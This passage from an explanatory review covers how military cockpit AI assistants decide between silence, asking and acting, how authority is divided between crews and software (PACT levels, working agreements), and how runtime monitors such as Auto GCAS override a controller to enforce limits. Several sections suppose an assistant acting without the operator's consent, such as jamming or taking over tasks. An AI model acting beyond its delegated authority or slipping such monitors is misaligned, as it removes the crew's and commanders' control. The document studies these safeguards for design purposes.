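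The threshold for acting falls when the commander's answer takes time. If D is the benefit lost while the commander reads the question and replies, asking is worth p(B − D) − Q, and acting is better than asking when p > (C − Q)/(C + D). With B at its original value of 5 and D at 3, the assistant asks when p is between 0.5 and 19/23 (about 0.83) and acts when p is higher.

Questions burden an overloaded commander more, which raises Q. If Q is 3, the assistant asks from 0.6 and acts above 0.85, but if Q is 4 or more, it doesn't ask at all and acts above 0.8. An overloaded commander would therefore get fewer questions and more unrequested jamming. Overload also affects C, because a commander with no time to look at the display may not notice that the jammer is on. If this doubles C to 40 while Q is 3, the threshold for action rises to 0.925.

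Horvitz describes the same two pressures on an office worker. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. A pilot under fire is usually both absorbed in a task and in a hurry, so a designer can't assume that a higher workload justifies more initiative. The table lists the cases.

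| Case (illustrative) | B | C | Q | Stays silent | Asks | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | 5 | 20 | 1 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| Jammer, slow answer (D = 3) | 5 | 20 | 1 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| Jammer, overloaded commander | 5 | 20 | 3 | below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| Jammer, overloaded commander likely to miss an error | 5 | 40 | 3 | below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.925 | above 0.925 |
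| Map | 3 | 1 | 1 | below 0.25 | never | above 0.25 |
| Map, pilot absorbed in another task | 3 | 3 | 2 | below 0.5 | never | above 0.5 |

The software has to estimate Q. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), which applies Horvitz's rule to assistants for programmers, suggests combining signs such as the programmer's typing speed, how long the keyboard has been idle and whether they have recently dismissed a suggestion. In a cockpit, the software could estimate Q using the Munich model of a helicopter crew's workload.

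### Waiting, and doing less

In the calculation so far, staying silent means missing the chance to help. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of civilian assistants built on language models, point out that a silent assistant can usually keep watching and act later, so the value of silence should include this option. Suppose that five more seconds of watching would show whether the commander is reaching for the jammer controls, and that the delay would reduce the benefit of helping by half a unit. Waiting is then worth 4.5p, which is better than asking at every probability and better than acting when p is below about 0.98. Tang and colleagues also show that a question has no value as a source of information if no possible answer would change what the assistant does next, as is often the case with "Threat detected, acknowledge?"

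LookOut waited before offering help, and waited longer when the message was longer, up to a limit. Horvitz had found this pattern when he recorded how long users read a message before opening the calendar themselves. The program also did less when its confidence was lower. If it could not work out the date of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the user to choose the day. A cockpit assistant could likewise centre the map on an unidentified radar without naming a type or proposing a route.

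Some recent language-model assistants make this choice continuously. At each step, *PASK* (2026), a system for everyday conversation and work, chooses between silence, a quick explanation that usually arrives within a second, and fuller help, for which it searches its memory of the user. Its design follows Horvitz's trade-off by weighing the usefulness of the help against the disruption of an unnecessary or badly timed interruption.

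### Intervening no more than necessary

Horvitz's rule starts from what the user wants. German designers of cockpit assistants started from what the flight needs. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* (2000) describes the ideal assistant as an electronic crew member, whose first duty is to guide the crew's attention to the "objectively most urgent task". Onken and Schulte, of the Bundeswehr University Munich, turned this into a sequence of escalating steps. By default the assistant leaves the crew alone for as long as possible. Then:

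1. If the crew's attention is not on the most urgent task, the assistant directs it there.
2. If the crew is still overloaded, the assistant simplifies the situation until people can handle it again.
3. If the crew cannot do the task at all and failure would cost too much, the assistant takes the task over, as a last resort.

The Munich helicopter assistant applies these rules through a series of checks. When it detects a neglected task, an approaching workload peak or a critical event, it first checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. If not, it simulates the extra work to see whether the crew could cope. If they could, it displays a message and highlights the objects concerned. If they couldn't, it can add a button that carries out the proposed solution, or it can raise the level of automation for another task. It takes over only when the risk is high or extreme and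 the crew can't manage. A synthetic voice then announces what it has done, much as a human colleague would.

One case from the simulator resembles the radar example. The aircraft commander was busy with one uncrewed aircraft's reconnaissance task and forgot to assign another aircraft to scout the next leg of the helicopter's own route. The software predicted a workload peak and let the mission planner propose the missing task. Because the leg was directly ahead, it also accepted the proposal on the commander's behalf. The commander rated this very helpful. A highlight, the mildest step, would have added to the workload of a commander who was about to be overloaded.

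In emergencies the two approaches mostly agree. Lowering a forgotten landing gear just before touchdown has an enormous benefit and little downside, so the expected-utility threshold is close to zero, and the action also passes the Munich test for taking over. The approaches differ on small conveniences. With the numbers above, an assistant using Horvitz's rule changes the map at p = 0.3 even when the pilot has time to spare, whereas an assistant following Onken and Schulte doesn't intervene while the pilot is coping. This restraint is meant to keep the crew involved in the work. Calculating expected utility one action at a time misses that benefit unless someone adds it, because each act of help looks worthwhile on its own.

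Horvitz's rule and the Munich rules also differ in whose judgement counts. In Horvitz's rule, p is the probability that the operator wants the action. A pilot fixated on a target may not want to hear about fuel, so p could be low and the assistant would stay silent. Under the Munich rules the assistant interrupts because fuel is "objectively" more urgent, meaning more urgent according to the software's model of the mission, which can be wrong.

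The Munich rules also require numbers, because someone has to set the workload at which a crew counts as overloaded and the level of risk that justifies taking over. But they never allow the assistant to take over a task whose failure would be tolerable, however convenient that would be or however overloaded the crew is. Under the plain utility rule, a high enough Q can lead the assistant to act without being asked. A designer could combine the approaches by using the Munich steps to limit the options and expected utility to choose among those that remain.

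### Experiments with unrequested help

The pilots in the Munich trial judged the assistant's timing right in 78% of the 45 interventions reviewed. They found its help excessive in 11% of cases and insufficient in 14%. These ratings can't show whether an assistant that intervened more or less readily would have done better.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, did compare conditions, but only for work on the ground. Eight licensed pilots, one of whom flew Black Hawks, went through nine preflight procedures in a virtual Black Hawk cockpit under three conditions: with only a checklist and error warnings, with added guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with guidance that a small language model adapted to readings of blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The guidance came unasked when a pilot had made no correct move for ten seconds. It was given as text, speech or a virtual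 hand pointing to the right control.

Pilots' error rate was about 36% lower with the checklist alone than with the adaptive system, a statistically significant difference, and the adaptive system did no better on errors than random guidance. According to the paper's abstract, completion times were shorter, but the difference was not significant. The brain readings were better in one respect, since pilots spent more time in what the software classed as an optimal state of working memory. Several pilots also praised the timing of the guidance in interviews. Wen and colleagues suggest that the tips made pilots complacent, whereas the checklist alone forced them to concentrate. The study covered only eight pilots and one routine task, but it suggests that unrequested help should not be judged by how much pilots like it.

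*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in the form of coloured markers on possible targets. Seventeen people, with an average age of 24, watched the view from a simulated drone through a virtual-reality headset and had about two and a half seconds to classify each object as a target or not. The marker's colour showed the AI's classification, which participants knew could be wrong. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other. When the AI was right, participants were right 87% of the time with the fast version and 90% with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50% with the fast version and 61% with the slow one.

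Baker and colleagues conclude that an instant cue pre-empts people's judgement, while a delayed one gives them time to look first. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because speed and accuracy changed together, so participants may have treated the two versions differently for other reasons. They also didn't fly the drone, and a pilot with more to do might rely more on the marker. If the explanation is right, C depends partly on when the assistant speaks, because a wrong suggestion does more harm before the operator has looked than after.

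The harm from interruptions also builds up in real emergencies. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a review for NASA, begins with Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that suffered an engine failure after leaving Singapore in 2010. Debris damaged many systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through a large number of alerts, which often told them to repeat the same actions. Meanwhile, a fuel leak was making the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew could plan the landing only after they set the list of alerts aside and worked out what still functioned.

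Most of those alerts would probably have passed Horvitz's test one at a time. But each new message delays the response to earlier ones, so the twentieth interruption is more disruptive than the first, and the alerting software could not account for this. An assistant for a crew that also receives messages from several uncrewed aircraft would need one component to choose among all the interruptions, because the crew can receive far too many if each device evaluates only its own messages.

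Evidence from other civilian work is further from combat. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) studied people learning to program with an AI that offered unprompted suggestions. People working alone with the AI were more likely to use its suggestions than people working in pairs. Pairs ignored many suggestions unless they fitted the conversation, and sometimes muted the AI when it talked over them. If this carries over to a two-person crew, an interruption also does harm by disrupting the crew's conversation, which separate workload estimates for each pilot would miss.

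Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of office meetings with an AI and asked how they would feel in that team. Less proactive AIs generally left people with a stronger sense that the work was theirs. The participants only imagined being in the team, but some of the studies the paper reviews involved people using real systems. In one, people preferred a service robot that guessed their needs and asked for confirmation over one that acted without asking. In another, users hid private details in video faster and missed fewer of them when an AI flagged many possible cases than when it flagged only high-confidence cases. In terms of the formula, the robot's users valued being asked, while the video editors could reject false alarms with so little effort that it was better for the software to suggest more.

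### Can anyone know the utilities in combat?

Someone could accept all this algebra and still object that it is useless in war. The value of switching on a jammer depends on how the enemy reacts and what other units are doing, much of which neither the commander nor the software knows. There is also no agreed unit for comparing a second of a pilot's attention with a lost aircraft or a dead civilian. The 5, 20 and 1 in the formula are therefore guesses, even though they look like measurements.

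Horvitz, writing about office software, argued that a system doesn't have to calculate utilities, because designers or users can set the thresholds directly, as LookOut's users could. But thresholds set this way still imply utilities, so anyone who writes a fixed rule for an assistant has compared utilities, whether or not they wrote the comparison down.

A threshold for acting implies an exchange rate between unwanted actions and missed opportunities. If an assistant acts at probability t and otherwise stays silent, then t = C/(B + C), so C/B = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 80% treats an unwanted action as four times as bad as a missed opportunity, and a threshold of 99% treats it as 99 times as bad. Now suppose the assistant must always ask before jamming, even when it is 99% sure of the commander's wishes. If answers are quick, this rule makes sense in terms of utility only if one unwanted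 transmission is at least as bad as 100 questions. The officers who wrote the rule may well agree that it is. If they don't, or if their rule for flares implies a very different exchange rate, the discrepancy is worth discussing before anyone flies.

The reply is right that a fixed rule implies a ratio, but nobody has to believe in that ratio. An officer may choose a fixed rule because crews can remember it, testers can check it and everyone can predict what the machine will do. A defender of utilities could count predictability as another benefit, but if one can justify any rule by adding a suitable benefit afterwards, the claim that every rule implies utilities means little.

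The exact values matter less than the objection suggests. Suppose the benefit of wanted jamming is anywhere from 2 to 10, the harm of unwanted jamming is anywhere from 10 to 40, and the burden of a question is still 1. For all these values, the assistant should ask when the probability that jamming is wanted is between 0.5 and 0.9. The choice of values affects the decision only outside that range, and a cautious designer can have the assistant ask up to 0.975, the highest threshold for action that these values produce.

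The harder number to estimate may be p. A threshold of 0.95 is only useful if the operator wants the action about 95 times in 100 when the software reports 0.95. By an ordinary statistical calculation, telling a true 95% from a true 90% takes around 200 comparable cases, and few air forces will have that many of a crew surprised by a radar. As Tang and colleagues note, usage data also record whether a user accepted an offer of help, but may not record that the user needed help when the assistant stayed silent. If engineers tune the assistant on accepted offers alone, it will get better at choosing easy moments, which may not be the moments when crews need it.

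In Tang and colleagues' scheme, the software first removes every action that it has no verified permission to take, or that carries too high a chance of severe harm, and only then compares the value of the remaining actions. Giving forbidden actions a very large C would not reliably rule them out, because for any finite C there is some probability below 1 at which the calculation would still favor acting. Signs that the user would probably agree don't count as permission. In the scout helicopter, the commander may plainly want the jammer on when the command post has not delegated that decision. The assistant can then offer to request permission, but it may not transmit, however close p is to 1.

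## How is authority divided between operator and assistant?

An authority limit is usable in flight only if it specifies who may start an action, who approves it, how long that person has to respond, and what the machine does if they don't. Designers have mostly tried to settle these terms before take-off because a crew under fire has no time to negotiate them.

### Agreeing the terms before the flight

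In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the crew approved in advance the combinations of people and software that could carry out each task. Miller gives the example of the spot report, the message a crew sends to headquarters about an enemy it has met. The crew could permit any of three arrangements: the copilot handles the report alone, the software handles it with the copilot's final approval, or the software handles it without approval. The crew could also mark one arrangement as strongly preferred. The software then scored the permitted arrangements, weighing the crew's preference against benefits such as a lower workload. In a busy minute, the software might therefore send a report even if the crew preferred to send its own, but only if the crew had permitted that arrangement.

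The copilot has to know which arrangement the software has picked; otherwise, headquarters may get two reports or none. The 1998 simulator trials left out task allocation, so they provide no evidence on this.

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project for fast jets let the pilot set a level of authority for each task. It drew on earlier work on a "safety net", software that would take over from a pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented. Taylor, Brown and Dickson report in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* that operators accepted this idea guardedly, but that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The project responded with PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), in which the pilot makes a "contract" with the computer for each task at one of six levels.

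| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | At call | Advises if asked | Asks for advice, decides and acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises unasked | Accepts the advice or not, and acts |
| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts on its advice unless stopped | Can revoke the action |
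| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

The names of the four middle levels come from the terms armies use for one unit's support of another. Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. The computer first shows initiative at level 2.

A pilot can keep a preferred default for each task, choose a level while planning the mission, or change it in flight with buttons on the stick and throttle, a touch screen or speech. The computer can also change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with chaff, metallised strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. The default is level 5. When less than 30% of the chaff remains, the computer may move the task down to level 4, 2 or 0, but the contract rules out levels 3 and 1.

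The project's demonstration mission uses several contracts together. Within nine seconds of a missile radar appearing, the computer prompts the pilot for permission to jam it (level 3), recommends a turn across the radar beam (level 2), detects that chaff is running low, and announces a release that will go ahead unless the pilot cancels it (level 4). Stopping the jammer is a separate task, set at level 5 rather than level 3. This is sensible because a jammer left on keeps revealing its position to the enemy.

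One RAF test pilot flew these events successfully and repeatedly, which showed that the scheme could run at roughly the speed of combat. The demonstration was not a controlled experiment, so it did not establish whether pilots perform better with the scheme.

### Taking authority back

Under all these schemes, the pilot must be able to reverse what he or she has delegated. McDaniel, in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force laboratory paper from the late 1980s, had already tried to spell out what that requires. McDaniel treated each automated function as authority that the pilot has lent to a subsystem, on condition that it keeps performing acceptably. He proposed sixteen preliminary rules. Those that bear most directly on authority are:

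- The pilot can override, disable or disconnect any automated function. If the function is critical, one control action must be enough.
- Software cannot take the whole decision to fire weapons. The pilot must at least give informed consent to an otherwise automatic process.
- Before software takes over from an incapacitated pilot, it must query the pilot and get no response.
- If a delay is running, the display shows the time left.
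- After an override, the function holds a safe or neutral state until the pilot's first control input.

McDaniel called management by consent "consent automation", and management by exception with a fixed veto window "optional consent". The screen can look almost the same in both cases, so a pilot who forgets which one applies may think that not responding will stop an action when it will allow it. This is one reason for two of the sixteen rules, the one about displaying the time left and the one requiring all automated functions in an aircraft to work consistently.

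The rules can conflict. For example, a jet diving at the ground may not have time to query its unconscious pilot. McDaniel accepted that designers could not always apply the rules strictly and would need agreed trade-offs. He also left open how much a pilot must know for consent to be informed. Pressing the button without having looked at the target is hardly the kind of consent that the rule intends.

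A more fundamental limit on the right to override is the time a pilot needs to use it. By McDaniel's estimate, a pilot who watches an automated function continuously can intervene in about one second. A pilot attending to something else needs several seconds to notice the fault, understand it and decide what to do, and in many situations the aircraft would not survive that long. The right to override is therefore most useful to pilots who are already watching the function. Pilots dare not look away from a critical function unless it is perfectly reliable, so automating a less reliable one frees none of their attention.

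### Calling a play

A PACT level determines who approves a task but specifies little about how to do it. If an aircraft commander wants a valley searched, the route, the choice of aircraft and the use of the sensors may matter more than who approves the search. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, based their solution on team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know what it involves because they have practised it. An operator can likewise call a named play for a group of uncrewed vehicles and specify as much or as little of the detail as the situation requires.

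This works only if operator and software share a model of the tasks, arranged as a hierarchy in which each play breaks down into smaller tasks. In the scout helicopter, calling a play might go like this:

1. The aircraft commander calls "scout the next leg".
2. The software looks up the play. It needs an aircraft, a route, a sensor plan and a way of reporting.
3. The commander fixes the points that matter. The leading aircraft must do the job, it must stay west of the river, and it must not transmit unless it finds something.
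4. The software fills in the rest. If no plan can satisfy every condition, it reports the conflict before any aircraft moves.
5. The commander accepts the plan, or goes further down the hierarchy and changes a part of it.

The commander can give the software a goal, all or part of a plan, a list of things to avoid or include, or priorities, such as "staying hidden matters more than speed". A commander in a hurry can give just the name of the play. People delegate to experienced subordinates in much the same way, sometimes telling them a great deal and sometimes almost nothing.

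In this example, only the commander takes the initiative. An assistant could also propose a play unasked, but someone would still have to decide whether the proposal needs consent. A play saves time only if someone has written it in advance. When the enemy does something new, the commander may have to steer aircraft individually, with little time to do so.

The US Air Force's IMPACT programme addressed the division of authority more directly. It built a prototype control station from which one operator can direct uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, for instance to defend a base. Its designers proposed "working agreements", which state how the operator and the software will share a task. Neighbouring civilian air traffic control centres use similar letters of agreement to settle how they hand aircraft to each other, so controllers don't have to renegotiate every flight. A working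 agreement can include conditions that a single number cannot express. For example, the software might assign vehicles to routine patrols by itself but need approval to take one away from a patrol that has found something. An early evaluation of the control station had only seven participants and tested the whole system, so it provides little evidence about the value of the agreements themselves.

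### An agreement for the scout helicopter

This table applies these ideas to the crew that has just met an unexpected radar. The illustration uses invented time limits and does not reproduce any armed force's rules.

| Action | Who may start it | Who approves | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route change | Either crew member or the assistant | The pilot | 15 seconds | The assistant queries both crew members. If neither responds, it flies the agreed escape route |
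| Jamming | Either crew member, the command post or the assistant | The aircraft commander if the command post has delegated the decision, otherwise the command post | 20 seconds | The jammer stays off and the proposal lapses |
| Handing a sensor to another aircraft | The aircraft commander or the assistant | Nobody in advance, but the aircraft commander can veto | 10 seconds | The hand-over goes ahead if the other aircraft has accepted it |
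| Weapon release | The aircraft commander or the command post | Whoever holds the authority to attack, after checking the target | 30 seconds, or less if the target moves | The weapon stays locked, and any new request starts from the beginning |

The last column distinguishes cases that a single level of autonomy would treat alike. The assistant may propose jamming and may initiate a sensor hand-over, but if no one answers, only the hand-over goes ahead. This is because the commander can take back a camera within seconds but cannot undo the enemy's detection of a jammer. The route change begins as management by consent and becomes automatic only after an unanswered query, as McDaniel's rule for incapacitated pilots requires. Weapon release is the only action the assistant may not even propose. This restriction is stricter than McDaniel's position, and the law on weapon release is a separate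 matter.

The utilities from the jammer example help to show what a missing answer should mean. Suppose the operator answers in time with probability r, whichever kind of consent applies. When the operator does answer, consent and exception lead to the same result. They differ only in the remaining cases:

value of exception − value of consent = (1 − r) × [pB − (1 − p)C]

With p, B and C as before, the bracket is positive when p > C/(B + C), which is also the threshold for choosing between action and silence. This threshold doesn't depend on r, so an operator who often misses messages makes the choice of default more important but doesn't change which default is better. With the invented values for the jammer (B = 5, C = 20), the assistant should not act without an answer when p is below 0.8. For a sensor hand-over that gains 2 points if wanted and loses 1 if not, it should go ahead without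 an answer whenever p is above a third.

The jamming row is stricter than this, because the jammer stays off without approval, even at p = 0.9. The formula also assumes that a missing answer is no evidence of what the operator wants. But a commander who read the proposal and disliked it might reasonably think that ignoring it was enough to reject it.

### Who changes the level?

A division of authority that suits a quiet transit may not suit an ambush. Researchers call automation adaptable when the human changes the level of automation, and adaptive when the system does. The Cognitive Cockpit allows both: the pilot can reset a level by hand, and the computer can change it under a pre-agreed rule.

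The case for adaptable automation is that people who change the level of automation themselves are more likely to know what it is. But changing it adds work when they are already overloaded, and they can forget which level they chose. McDaniel describes the loss of a B-1A bomber whose fuel system normally moved fuel around to keep the aircraft balanced. The pilot forgot that the system was in manual mode, and the cockpit did not show this adequately. When the wings moved forward, the aircraft became too tail-heavy, stalled and crashed, killing one crew member. Automatic stability control had masked the worsening handling until it was too late to recover.

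Adaptive automation needs no instruction from an overloaded pilot, and it can help one who is unable to ask. Its weakness is that the division of work shifts without the pilot having done anything. The Cognitive Cockpit's scenario contains a good example, though Taylor and colleagues don't present it as a problem. The jet has a fuel leak, and its pilot has been staring down at route information and has let altitude slip. The computer infers that the pilot is under stress and possibly disoriented. It then makes five changes:

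- Flight control goes from level 1 to 2, so the computer begins to advise unasked.
- Ground collision avoidance goes from 2 to 3.
- Electronic countermeasures go from 3 to 4, so they now operate unless the pilot stops them.
- Flares also go from 3 to 4.
- Missile avoidance manoeuvres go from 3 to 2, because fuel is short.

Each change is defensible, and the pilot agreed to the rules before the mission. But the computer is announcing five changes, one in the opposite direction to the rest, to a pilot it has just judged to be struggling. When the pilot in the story asks why, the computer replies "Reduced pilot capacity", which is true but doesn't help the pilot remember which weapons and defences now act by themselves. Fewer changes, or one change to a familiar emergency setting, might be better even if they suited each task slightly less well.

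Getting the pilot's agreement in advance answers the complaint that adaptive automation takes authority from the pilot. But a pilot may agree that the computer should have more freedom to release flares when the pilot is under stress, while imagining a different kind of stress from the kind that triggers the change.

### What operators did in experiments

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested delegation by play in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the condition, they could call plays, steer robots manually through waypoints, or do both.

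In the first experiment, plays raised the success rate and shortened the missions when participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third varied how freely participants could choose the detail of an instruction and the number of robots it applied to. Flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

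These results suggest that being able to choose how much to delegate is valuable as long as people have time to choose. Someone supervising eight robots may not have time to decide which ones need detailed instructions. The experiments also used a game, which lacks most of what makes authority difficult in war, such as civilians, a superior who has withheld permission, and weapons that cannot be recalled. The operator always did the delegating, so the experiments can't show whether people would do better if the software changed the division of work.

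*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly in a pilot study, though with only one aircraft under the participant's control. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter and had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air, keep out of forbidden airspace, avoid missiles and use information from an AI-driven drone. In the first condition they had no assistance. In the second they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the third an AI recommended taking over, and the participant accepted or refused. The averages were as follows.

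| Measure | No assistance | Pilot switches on autopilot | AI proposes takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64.37% | 81.25% | 88.75% |
| Missed strikes | 33.33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time (minutes) | 10.44 | 10.50 | 9.25 |
| Reported workload (out of 20) | 14.37 | 13.37 | 12.62 |
| Reported alertness (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3 | 4.37 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that performance improves and mental load falls as autonomy increases, but their study can't yet support that. They report neither the number of participants nor any test of statistical significance. Participants flew the three conditions in the order shown, then repeated them in the same order on a mission that changed only in details such as coordinates and radio frequencies. In each round, they therefore had the most practice by the time they reached the AI condition. The AI could also do more than the autopilot,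 because it could fly the aircraft to the next goal, so an advantage might come from that ability rather than from who suggested using it.

Its result on awareness is even harder to interpret. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on situation awareness, but the results table labels the score "situation complexity". The score fell from 14.4 without assistance to 11.62 with the AI. Paul and colleagues take this as a benefit, but a mission can feel simpler either because the pilot understands it better or because the pilot has stopped following parts of it.

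The AI did not take control without the participant's agreement in any of the three conditions. Paul and colleagues expect that a later version might bypass human selection when time is short. That would be adaptive automation in the full sense, and this study provides no evidence about how pilots would respond to it.

### Authority as a continuous quantity

Some recent proposals would do away with fixed levels and adjust the machine's authority all the time. The most explicit is a mathematical model by Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. It uses system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities rise and fall as they feed back on one another. The model tracks six quantities: human expertise, the AI's competence, shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust in the AI, the AI's authority, and the human's mental workload. Authority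 changes at this rate:

rate of change of authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty

In their example, a human and an AI spend an hour planning a cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city, and have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25, uncertainty at 0.35 and authority at 0.20. The three coefficients are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, so at the start the rate is:

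0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18

The AI's authority therefore begins to grow, even though Maathuis and Cools describe the uncertainty as elevated. They also state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but this equation does not ensure that. If uncertainty jumped to 1 at the start, authority would still grow slightly, at a rate of 0.0175. Authority falls only after trust or awareness has dropped, unless another part of the model reduces it, such as the loop that cuts authority when workload is too high.

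Similarly, in the simulation, trust and awareness rise for about thirty minutes, and the AI's authority grows gradually. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce that authority, and the AI abruptly loses all of it. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

Maathuis and Cools conclude from the results that the model is effective and useful. But no operator took part, and the "human" was a set of numbers with a starting expertise of 0.50. Because the simulation only works out what follows from its assumptions, it can't show that real planners lose trust at that speed, or that they would judge an attack better under this rule than under a fixed one. Some of the outcome is also built in, because the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has,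 so taking authority away lowers the advantage.

The workload equation has a more basic problem. Maathuis and Cools explain that autonomy reduces the human's workload, but the printed formula subtracts an amount proportional to the work still done by hand. As written, workload falls fastest when the AI has no authority. This may be a misprint, but anyone using the model would first have to resolve the discrepancy.

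Even with the equations repaired, a continuous scale would be hard to use as an authority limit. The model doesn't specify which actions become available at which value, so someone would have to decide that. Until then, a commander told that the assistant's authority has fallen from 0.47 to 0.41 doesn't know whether the jammer still needs approval. Under PACT, a change in jamming from level 3 to level 4 tells the pilot that it will now happen unless he or she stops it.

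## What keeps an assistant within its limits, even when the link is lost?

Once a crew and its superiors have agreed on an authority limit, something has to enforce it while the software is running. Engineers can rarely prove in advance that a large neural network will stay within a limit in every situation. Runtime assurance avoids the need for that proof by using a second, much simpler program to check the network during the flight and override it when it is about to break a limit.

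### How the override works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, start from a distinction between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at present. The safe set is smaller, and contains only states from which the vehicle can go on respecting the limit. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the safe set. For a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, with maximum braking a, the highest safe speed is:

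v = √(2ad)

A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² and is 40 m from its limit can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 m/s or less. At any higher speed it would cross the limit even if it braked immediately, so a monitor that acted only at the limit would be too late.

A car and a wall fit into one formula, but an aircraft over hills has too many variables for that. Its monitor usually simulates the recovery instead, many times a minute:

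1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre. It checks that the whole path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the aircraft can hold, such as a circle at a safe height.
4. If the path passes, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup controller flies the manoeuvre.

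When a command fails the check, the aircraft can still use the recovery that the previous check found. A recovery therefore always remains available, as long as the flight begins in a safe state and the simulation is accurate. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. They do have to verify the monitor initially, so many designers prefer simple switching rules and recoveries planned in advance. The monitor also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough.

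### The ground collision system

The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. In less than ten seconds the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. A warning sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft told the student three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

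On the ladder of initiative, Auto GCAS acts and reports, although a human is supposed to be flying the aircraft. McDaniel's rules would require it to query the pilot first, but there is no time for that, so it waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted.

Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, which looks odd for a system with that purpose. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance, and the detailed requirements suggest why:

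- To do no harm, the system must not act during air-to-air refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, or start one by hand.
- To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings. The pilot can choose a lower level of protection for flying close to the ground, or switch the system off.
- To prevent collisions, it must act when the predicted recovery path, with a margin, meets the terrain on its stored map.

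If it interfered too often, pilots would switch it off, and then it would prevent nothing.

In an invented example, a jet is 900 m above flat ground and descending at a steady 150 m/s. The recovery uses 450 m of height and the designers add a margin of 75 m, so the system must take over at 450 + 75 = 525 m. The jet will reach that height in (900 − 525)/150 = 2.5 seconds. If the pilot starts to pull up in that time, the recovery needs less height, and the system may never have to act.

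The margin can't be too large, because an early takeover feels like a false alarm. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. They rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, the designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds of "time available", the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. A takeover with less time than that doesn't count as a nuisance. In the example, the 75 m margin gives 75/150 = 0.5 seconds, well below the limit.

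False alarms are worse than early takeovers. One pilot in a study of the system's development thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Designers of a lift door can accept more false alarms to avoid missing a passenger, since an unnecessary reopening delays the lift by a few seconds and a missed passenger may be hurt.

The system returns control to the pilot as soon as it calculates that the jet will clear the terrain, even if the pilot is still unconscious. If the jet then starts another dive, the system has to act again. The display shows when a recovery starts and ends.

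The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count has a date, so the difference may be one later save. The potential benefit is large because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The saves are stronger evidence than most in this field because they happened in ordinary service, but the counts don't show how often the system acted needlessly or failed to act.

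### Learned pilots on the X-62A

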